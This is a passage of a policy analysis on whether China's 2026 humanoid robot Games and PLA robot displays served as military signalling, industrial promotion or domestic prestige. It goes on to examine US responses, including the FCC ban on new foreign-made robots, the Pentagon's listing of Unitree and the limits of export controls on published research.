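Engineers made radio conditions at the Games as good as they could. The telecoms company China Unicom supplied a support team of 335 people, gave each robot its own network identity, kept the competition's traffic separate from the broadcasters' and held delays below 30 milliseconds. At DARPA's 2015 final, the organisers deliberately degraded communications, and operators waited around 30 seconds for a full picture. An enemy would disrupt communications more than DARPA did. The Games therefore provide almost no evidence about how remote-controlled robots perform under jamming, the condition that matters most for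 the hands.

The robots also had trouble stopping. People's Daily Online (2026) published an expert's explanation of why robots in the 100-metre race always finish by crashing into a wall. A wall may be the quickest way to stop a machine that runs faster than Usain Bolt, but on a battlefield there would rarely be one where the robot needed to stop.

The Games also included practical tasks in nine settings, including factories, hotels, homes and emergency rescue. The company behind Tiangong named long inspection rounds, logistics and disaster relief as future uses of what it had learned on the track, but did not mention the army.

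### The parade and the Taiwan film

China marked 80 years since Japan's defeat with a military parade in Beijing on September 3, 2025. Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un attended, and the unmanned ground equipment included armed robot wolves. The parade fits the idea of a deterrent signal better than any robot race does, because the military organised it and displayed weapons to a foreign audience. But a few minutes on a smooth avenue reveal little about how the robots would perform in combat. The parade also included China's nuclear missiles, which are a stronger deterrent.

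In December 2025 the PLA's Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, released an AI-generated montage of humanoid and four-legged robots overwhelming the island's defences. Baptista describes the scene as a hypothetical future conflict. Making the montage required no real robots, so a weak army could have produced it as easily as a strong one. It also did not commit the command to anything, because nobody promised to act by any date.

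The film is still some evidence of the PLA's intentions. The command chose to show robots to frighten Taiwan or encourage viewers at home, and PLA writers had already argued that machines could reduce casualties in street fighting on the island.

### The robot soldier before the Zhuhai airshow

State television's military channel broadcast a report on a "robot soldier" on December 3, 2026, four days before the opening of the Zhuhai airshow, China's largest. The robot is slightly taller than the reporter and can carry a helmet and a chest rig, according to China.com's *中国人形机器兵亮相航展* (2026). It crawls, and it squats to direct a robot wolf forward. Another robot wolf carries explosives for a suicide attack. People's Daily Online added that the humanoid can place a demolition charge and that developers are simulating its use in street fighting.

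Under the stated division of labour, robot wolves scout, shoot and accompany troops, while the humanoid deals with doors, stairs, vehicle hatches and control panels. This division is sensible and follows DARPA's reasoning from 2012, with weapons added.

The robot can also copy an operator's movements, like the one the PLA showed in Nanjing. If an operator controlled it that way in the footage, the crawling shows the operator's skill as much as the robot's. 박 reported that the footage came from a weapons test site, where the film crew could repeat a scene until it worked. The gesture to the robot wolf seems to be for show, because two robots on the same network can exchange commands by radio. A hand signal would be useful if an enemy jammed the radio, but only if the wolf could recognise it, and the reports do not describe that ability.

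### Was deterrence the purpose?

Analysts expected the Zhuhai show to be more about strategic signalling than sales, meant to deter rivals and show off technology, according to AsiaOne's *China to showcase stealth jets, robot soldiers at its biggest air show* (2026). Collin Koh of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore said the show as a whole, including its stealth fighters and carrier aircraft, had a "very heavy strategic signalling element". He said nobody knows whether the PLA, which lacks recent battle experience, can make its systems work together, but the organisers want foreigners to believe it can.

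Export policy makes the sales motive even less likely, since a company does not usually launch a product for foreign buyers in the week its government restricts exports of such machines. On November 30, three days before the broadcast, China announced controls on certain items related to legged robots. Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026) quotes a commerce ministry spokesperson saying that the items have clear dual-use attributes and could be used for reconnaissance and bomb disposal. AsiaOne noted that the controls would limit foreign orders for Norinco's robot.

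The two announcements send different messages. The ministry said that it wanted to meet its non-proliferation obligations, had told other governments in advance and was ready to talk. State television then showed a soldier robot. Imbrie and colleagues call sending several signals at once multivalent signalling, and warn that the messages may contradict each other. Song Zhongping, a Chinese military expert, gave both messages in one Global Times interview, quoted by AsiaOne. He said that humanoids could support troops or become lethal weapons, and that China was worried about their conversion into lethal weapons.

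The export control is the more expensive of the two signals because it may cost Chinese firms sales. A government could accept that loss to show restraint, but it could also do so to keep useful technology from rivals, or to gain a bargaining position after the United States had restricted Chinese robots.

After the Games, PLA Daily called for faster work on robotic "combatants", which also counts against deterrence as the main purpose. A writer who wanted to frighten foreigners would have said that the combatants were ready. The article shows that the PLA's own newspaper looked for military lessons in the Games, not that the organisers staged them to send a military message.

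Robots are also a poor way to signal resolve, however good they become. Dennis Hong, a mechanical engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Baptista that a robot becomes expendable if losing it saves a human life. That is an excellent reason to use robots, but it means that a government sending them to a disputed island risks only money. If it sent soldiers, it would risk their deaths and would find it humiliating to withdraw after losing some.

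Wargames with other uncrewed weapons suggest that robots at the front would be a weaker warning than soldiers, but that their destruction would be less likely to start a larger war. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a RAND wargame set in a future crisis in East Asia and concludes that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. In that game, the speed of autonomous systems also led to escalation that no player had intended. In Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022), national security professionals responded with more restraint to the shooting down of a drone than of a crewed aircraft. Neither study involved walking robots or public shows, so the results may not carry over.

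### Industrial promotion

The timing of the August events suggests a commercial purpose. The World Robot Conference opened in Beijing on August 19 with more than 300 exhibitors from 26 countries, Unitree listed its shares the same day, and the Games began that Saturday. At least 46 robotics-related companies were then waiting to list in Hong Kong, according to Xinhua, and China had more than 140 humanoid makers. Those companies needed investors and customers, and few of the 140 were probably well known.

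Chinese commentary on the Games was also mostly about industry. The People's Daily titled its closing report *赛场竞技，比的是产业内功* (2026), roughly "the contest measures an industry's inner strength". In an interview published by the state broadcaster CCTV News, Liu Xingliang, a researcher at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called the Games a "big drill" for the robot industry, using a term from military training. He said a trade stand shows whether a robot can do something, while an arena shows whether it does it well, and that every public fault puts pressure on the makers of joints, sensors and batteries to improve. State television invites friendly experts, but Liu's point about public faults also explains why a rival can learn from a live contest.

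Humanoid robots are far more prominent at shows than in factories. According to MERICS, a German research institute on China, the country produced 12,800 humanoids in 2025, a tiny part of its robot production. Most industrial robots there are fixed machines that do one job. Humanoids are famous but have few established uses, so their makers have good reason to advertise them.

A robot show can be both promotion and a military signal. Wars use up equipment, so a country that can make robots by the thousand has an advantage even if each one is mediocre. But a rival can judge that capacity from production figures without watching robot races. Those figures are also harder to fake than a film, because customers, suppliers and shareholders would notice missing robots.

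### Prestige at home

Liu also said that a humanoid's commercial value lies in carrying things in a factory or sorting goods in a warehouse, not in winning the 100 metres. If so, the organisers had little industrial reason to make that race a highlight. They could have timed robots unloading a lorry, but they picked contests with famous human records and invited Chinese sports stars, including the former football international Yang Chen, to compete against the robots. Those choices make sense for a home audience that knows the athletes.

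The gala fits the prestige reading most clearly, because it is made for Chinese families. That reading also explains why the robots' failures at the Games did no harm. Baptista reports that spectators cheered both the robots' progress and their stumbles, so falling over was part of the entertainment. This makes the Games a weaker military signal. In the worked example, a contest is convincing because failure is damaging, and a fall is less damaging when it amuses the crowd.

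The evidence that prestige was a motive is still indirect. Viewing habits and cheering show that people enjoyed the robots, but not that the robots improved their opinion of the government or the army. A survey of Chinese viewers before and after the gala could test whether their opinions changed.

### How Americans responded

The main official American response to Chinese robots came in July 2026, a month before the second Games, when the United States restricted new foreign-made models. According to Quartz (2026), an interagency body convened by the White House had found that connected robots could be used to watch Americans or help foreign intelligence services, and that attackers could take direct control of them. The body also cited dependence on overseas factories. Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, said the aim was to "secure America's critical supply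 chains."

These worries concern robots that Americans buy, not an army of humanoids abroad. An analyst quoted by PBS treated the measure as economic, saying it would shield American developers from price competition without slowing China much. If the marathons and the gala influenced the officials at all, it was by making Chinese robots look like successful products.

Press coverage of the Chinese humanoid boom was divided at the time of the Games. In *Humanoid 'Olympics' reveal why the US can't compete with China's robots*, Thompson (2026) treated the Games as proof of China's industrial advantage. In the same week, CBS News' *Humanoid robot soldiers likely only 5-10 years away* (2026) reported the forecast of a Chinese robot developer, who added that everything depends on who controls the machines.

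Specialists have taken the military message seriously but have not fully accepted it. In September, Sam Bresnick of CSET discussed with Sky News how China uses robotics to signal military strength (listed under *Will China deploy humanoid robots to fight?*, 2026). Aaron Johnson, a mechanical engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Baptista that robots are still unreliable outside controlled demonstrations and that battlefields are too unpredictable for them.

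Such remarks come from people journalists chose to call, and they are weak evidence of what military planners privately believe. Researchers could learn more by showing one group of American officers the robot soldier footage, another the half marathon results and a third only China's production figures, then asking all of them how soon they expect to face Chinese humanoids in combat. If the footage changed officers' expectations more than the race results did, edited film would be influencing them more than better evidence does.

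## Controls on foreign-made robots and on published research

In the summer of 2026, the United States began restricting Chinese robots in its own market. On June 8 the Pentagon listed Unitree as a Chinese military company. On July 28 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve most electronic devices before anyone can import or sell them, stopped approving new models of foreign-made mobile robots. These measures can reduce the risk of spying and sabotage inside the United States, but they don't limit what the PLA buys in China or what published research Chinese engineers read.

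### The July 2026 decision

The FCC cannot approve anything on its Covered List of equipment that security officials consider an unacceptable risk. At first the list covered equipment from specific companies, such as Huawei. Since December 2025 the commission has also added whole categories of foreign-made products, starting with drones, then consumer routers, and in July power inverters and "advanced robotic devices".

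Under a 2019 law, the FCC can add equipment to its list only after a finding by Congress or security officials, and it must then do so. The White House group sent its finding on robots on July 27. According to the FCC (2026), the group feared that dependence on foreign supply could disrupt the economy and that hacked robots could threaten critical infrastructure. Officials also expected the armed forces to rely increasingly on robots. Engadget's *The US is banning foreign-made humanoid robots and power inverters* quotes their conclusion that "it is vital that we have a secure domestic supply chain".

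Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out the definition. A robot is covered if it meets all of these conditions:

- It can move on the ground.
- It works at a distance from a person, following commands, sensor data or both.
- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station.
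- It has a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software, on board or remote, that controls its movement, perception or data collection.

Humanoids and robot dogs easily meet these conditions, and so do many robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers. In August the FCC said warehouse vehicles that follow a fixed path may also count, according to Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026). The definition does not depend on legs or military use, and it excludes fixed factory arms, medical devices, drones, and road, rail and underwater vehicles.

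### How a robot counts as foreign

The FCC does not look at the maker's nationality. A robot escapes the list if it is a "domestic end product" under the Buy American rules for government purchases, which means that a company must make it in the United States and that the following share must exceed 65 percent:

domestic share = cost of US-made components / cost of all components

Suppose the parts of a robot dog cost $4,000, including $1,500 for imported motors and sensors. The domestic share is 62.5 percent, so the robot counts as foreign even if workers in Ohio assemble it. If the maker replaces $300 of the imported parts with domestic ones at the same price, the share rises to 70 percent and the robot passes. It would fail again in 2029, when the threshold increases to 75 percent.

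Parts made in allied countries count as foreign, according to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). Ghost Robotics buys its motors from South Korea, so they would count as foreign parts in any new model it designs. A new version of ANYmal, the Swiss robot dog that won DARPA's underground contest, would need special approval unless its maker moved production to the United States. Actuators sold on their own are not covered, so an American company can still import Chinese ones and build a robot around them, within the cost limit.

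Lawyers differ on how strict that limit is. Morgan Lewis notes that the Buy American rules generally waive the component test for goods sold off the shelf to the public. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), which relies on the FCC's FAQ, treats the 65 percent share as a requirement. If the waiver applies, a company could assemble a robot dog in the United States almost entirely from Chinese parts and sell it as domestic.

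### Existing models and federal buyers

Models that the FCC approved before July 28 can stay on sale, and owners can keep using them. Unitree told investors on July 31 that its main products were still authorized but that future ones might be unable to enter the US market, according to *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* (Ma, 2026).

FCC rules from 2025 would have stopped makers from changing these older models, even to fix a security hole. The commission therefore issued a waiver (FCC, 2026) that allows software updates until at least January 1, 2029. Hardware changes still need individual permission. The FCC first gave such permission to a robot maker or user in October, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *Covered List Roundup*. The recipient was apparently Intel, which received a waiver for its foreign-made factory robots (TechRadar, *The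 FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*).

The decision also does not restrict federal purchases, according to an FCC fact sheet. The FCC regulates what companies may sell on the open market, while separate laws govern government buying. The decision would therefore not stop an Army laboratory from buying a Unitree robot, even though officials had just found that foreign robots pose an unacceptable risk. Neither set of rules stops local police from buying approved models. Fiorillo, the Boston Dynamics lawyer, told Congress in June that public safety agencies in five states had recently adopted Chinese robot dogs.

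### The route to conditional approval

A foreign maker can ask the Department of War, as the defence department now calls itself, to exempt a robot or a class of robots. Applications close on January 1, 2028. Morgan Lewis describes three kinds of information that applicants must provide:

- *Ownership*, including everyone who holds at least 5 percent of the company, the nationality of its executives, and any foreign government support.
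- *Supply*, including a full list of parts with their countries of origin, the origin of the software, and any part with a single supplier.
- *A plan to manufacture in the United States*, with dates, investment, expected hiring and factory space in square feet.

The company then reports on the plan every quarter. The department's decision is final, and a company that knowingly misleads the government loses its approval and can't apply again.

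Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* describes an exemption application as highly unlikely to succeed if the company relies significantly on Chinese suppliers, even if it promises to manufacture in the United States. Consistent with that forecast, the first robot exemption went to a Swedish company, Husqvarna, in September. It covers four lawn-mower platforms and has no end date, according to Davis (2026) in *FCC Grants First Robotics Ban Exemption to a Robomower Company*. By the end of October, 13 robot makers had exemptions, but the large Chinese vacuum brands Roborock, Dreame and Ecovacs did not, according to another German website's count cited by Schock (2026) in *US-Saugroboter-Bann*.

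The technology reporter Sean Hollister, whom FindLaw cites, objected that applicants don't have to answer questions about a product's security measures. He is nearly right, since the closest questions cover where the software comes from and who issues its updates. Those matter because an update can make a safe robot start spying. But applicants don't have to show that the robot encrypts its camera feed or that an outside tester has tried to break into it, so the process is better at finding supply risks than security flaws.

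### Security flaws in Unitree robots

The officials had real incidents to point to. K&L Gates describes three that they cited, and two of them involve Unitree.

In spring 2025, researchers reported a possible factory-installed backdoor in Unitree's Go1, the model that US Marines had armed with a rocket launcher. The robot connected to a remote-access service in China, through which an outsider could see its camera feed and control it. Wireless Estimator's *FCC adds foreign-made robots, power inverters to covered list* reports that researchers later found the backdoor running on the networks of MIT, Princeton, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Waterloo in Canada.

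That September, researchers published UniPwn, an attack through the Bluetooth connection of the Go2, the larger B2 and two Unitree humanoids. It gives a nearby attacker complete control of the robot's computer. A hijacked robot can then use the same attack on others within range, so the infection could spread through a fleet without the attacker's help.

The third incident, in early 2026, exposed live cameras, microphones and floor plans from thousands of household robots.

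These accounts are strong evidence that strangers could take over the robots, but none shows that the Chinese government did so or that Unitree left the holes deliberately. A remote-access service can be a spying tool or a leftover from customer support, and it is equally dangerous to the owner either way. The PLA may have the same problem. It has modified Go2s in its western formations, and unless its engineers replaced the software, an enemy within Bluetooth range might have been able to seize them.

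The import ban is poorly suited to these flaws. The Go2 and the humanoids that UniPwn can hijack remain on sale if the FCC had already approved them, and the software waiver helps their owners more than the ban does. An American robot with equally careless Bluetooth code would be legal to sell. The ban is better suited to the danger that a foreign maker might be forced to misuse its access to thousands of robots during a crisis, which nobody can test for in advance. Fiorillo similarly told Congress that it can be practically impossible to rule out tampering by the manufacturer.

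### The Pentagon listing and the GUARD Act

In June the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies and called it a "contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base", according to Martina. The listing limits the US military's future use of Unitree's technology, and so restricts some of what the FCC left unrestricted a month later. It is not a sanction, and American civilians can still buy from the company.

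The Pentagon's phrase fits Unitree's sales to defence-licensed universities and its founder's seat on the standards committee. It does not mean that Unitree itself armed a robot, which would have broken the company's 2022 promise.

Congress may go further. The annual defence bill that the House of Representatives passed on July 22 contains the Guarding Unregulated AI Robots from Deployment Act, or GUARD Act. It would prohibit the Pentagon from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries, including China, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026). As described there, it would not cover robot dogs, the only Unitree machines the US military is known to have used or sought. The act does not appear to have become law by early December 2026.

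### China's response

China's embassy in Washington accused the United States of "market distortion and unilateral bullying" and said that Chinese companies were making new technology affordable, Martina reported. China also threatened to retaliate. Its November export controls on legged-robot items may be that retaliation, but the commerce ministry did not cite the American ban as a reason for them. In June, before either step, Fiorillo had warned Congress to expect China to put pressure on the American robot industry as it had with rare-earth minerals, which are used in electric-motor magnets.

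### Why anyone could read the actuator research

US export rules cover information as well as goods. Under the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, emailing drawings of a controlled machine to an engineer abroad can be an export, just as shipping the machine is.

U.S. export controls do not cover most published information, meaning information that anyone can get and pass on without restriction, such as from a journal, library, open conference or public website. A second exemption covers fundamental research, which is science and engineering whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, as long as the researchers have not agreed to secrecy for commercial or security reasons. Research can qualify even if the military funds it. A 1985 presidential directive set the policy behind the exemption, which is that fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far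 as possible and the government should classify whatever it needs to keep secret.

DARPA could therefore pay for the Cheetah's actuators, and MIT could publish their dimensions and test results, without an export licence. Nor was a licence needed to publish the Penn paper or Katz's thesis on the smaller Mini Cheetah, including the circuit files and software he put online. An engineer in Hangzhou could download this material without breaking any export rule, and building a robot in China from a public paper is not an American export. Patents could in principle have prevented some of the copying, but a patent applies only in the country that grants it.

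Unlike published research, a finished actuator is still subject to export controls because it is a physical product. The US government could require a licence to ship one to China, but this would achieve little, since Katz bought his motors from a Chinese supplier.

To keep such designs from foreign readers, an agency would have to write limits on publication into the contract before the research starts. The work would then no longer count as fundamental research, and the laboratory might need licences before its foreign students could work on the controlled parts. DARPA did the opposite with its rescue contest.

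### The measures and the three routes

The American measures have very uneven effects on the three ways this technology reaches an army: adoption of the same machine, reuse of designs, and movement of people and firms.

| Measure | Same machine | Designs and parts | People and firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered List | Keeps new foreign models off the US commercial market | Does not restrict papers, or parts sold separately | Pushes makers to build in the United States |
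| Pentagon listing | Limits US military use of Unitree robots | No direct effect | No direct effect |
| GUARD Act, if enacted | Would stop the Pentagon buying Chinese humanoids | No direct effect | No direct effect |
| Export rules | Can require licences for robots and parts that leave the country | Exempt published research | Can limit the sharing of unpublished know-how |

The first three measures concern American buyers. A PLA unit can still buy a Go2 in China, and Chinese laboratories still have the Cheetah papers. The ban could reduce Unitree's sales and leave it less money for research, but investors did not seem worried when its shares began trading three weeks after the decision.

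Restrictions on goods that the Chinese robotics sector still imports, such as AI processors, would do more to limit the PLA. But controls on those chips are meant to limit AI in general, and a remote-controlled robot dog does not need the best ones.

### Protection or production

Supporters of the ban care most about timing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots* argues that the government acted before foreign robots became as embedded in homes and factories as foreign telecoms equipment had in communications networks. The foundation calls the ban mainly a security measure but also welcomes the protected market it gives American manufacturers.

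Boston Dynamics had already complained to Congress about Chinese prices. Fiorillo said these prices were possible only with government support, and that Chinese firms deliberately overproduced or sold below cost. By this account, Spot dominated the market for research robots from 2020 to 2022, until laboratories switched to cheaper Chinese models that were "good enough". Fiorillo expected the same to happen in factories, policing and perhaps defence, as it already had with drones.

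The loss of the research market is plausible, since American laboratories describe buying Unitree dogs for their low price. The claim about selling below cost is harder to assess. Fiorillo cited China's large subsidies to industry as a whole and the "little giant" status that brings Unitree and other companies tax cuts and grants. This shows that Unitree had help, but not that a Go2 sells for less than it costs to build. Unitree's in-house motors and simple construction would lower its costs even without subsidies.

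Besides protection, Fiorillo's testimony called for tax incentives, a national commission on robotics, and support for parts made in allied countries such as South Korea, Japan and Taiwan. Kenneally of Ghost Robotics, who is exploring production in Taiwan, told Martina there was "absolutely no path forward" without allies. The FCC's rule covers every foreign country and counts allied parts as foreign, so on this point it works against two of the American companies it is meant to help.

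The university researchers whom Martina interviewed wanted help with production, not secrecy. Vijay Kumar, the dean of engineering at Penn, said the United States was strong in innovation and software but needed the capital, skilled workers and parts suppliers to make its inventions in quantity. Help with production would not address worries about data and remote control, which could justify a ban on some foreign robots even if the ban created no factories.

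RoboStore, the main North American distributor of Unitree's robots, had sold more than 1,500 machines and worked with over 150 universities. In response to the ban, it now plans to build its own robots on Long Island, according to Ars Technica's *US distributor of China's most popular humanoid robots pivots after US ban* (2026). The ban's supporters hoped for this kind of change, but production has not started, and the robots will help American suppliers only if they use American parts.

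The policy may hurt researchers before it helps manufacturers. K&L Gates reports that companies can import a limited number of unapproved devices for research and development, and that the FCC has proposed cutting the limit for foreign-made robots from 4,000 to 40. Forty robots would be enough for one laboratory but not for a distributor that supplies 150 universities. Chinese analysts told Ma that the restrictions could slow American robotics research. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but American laboratories did come to rely on cheap Chinese robots, and nobody in the United States yet sells a robot dog at a similar price.
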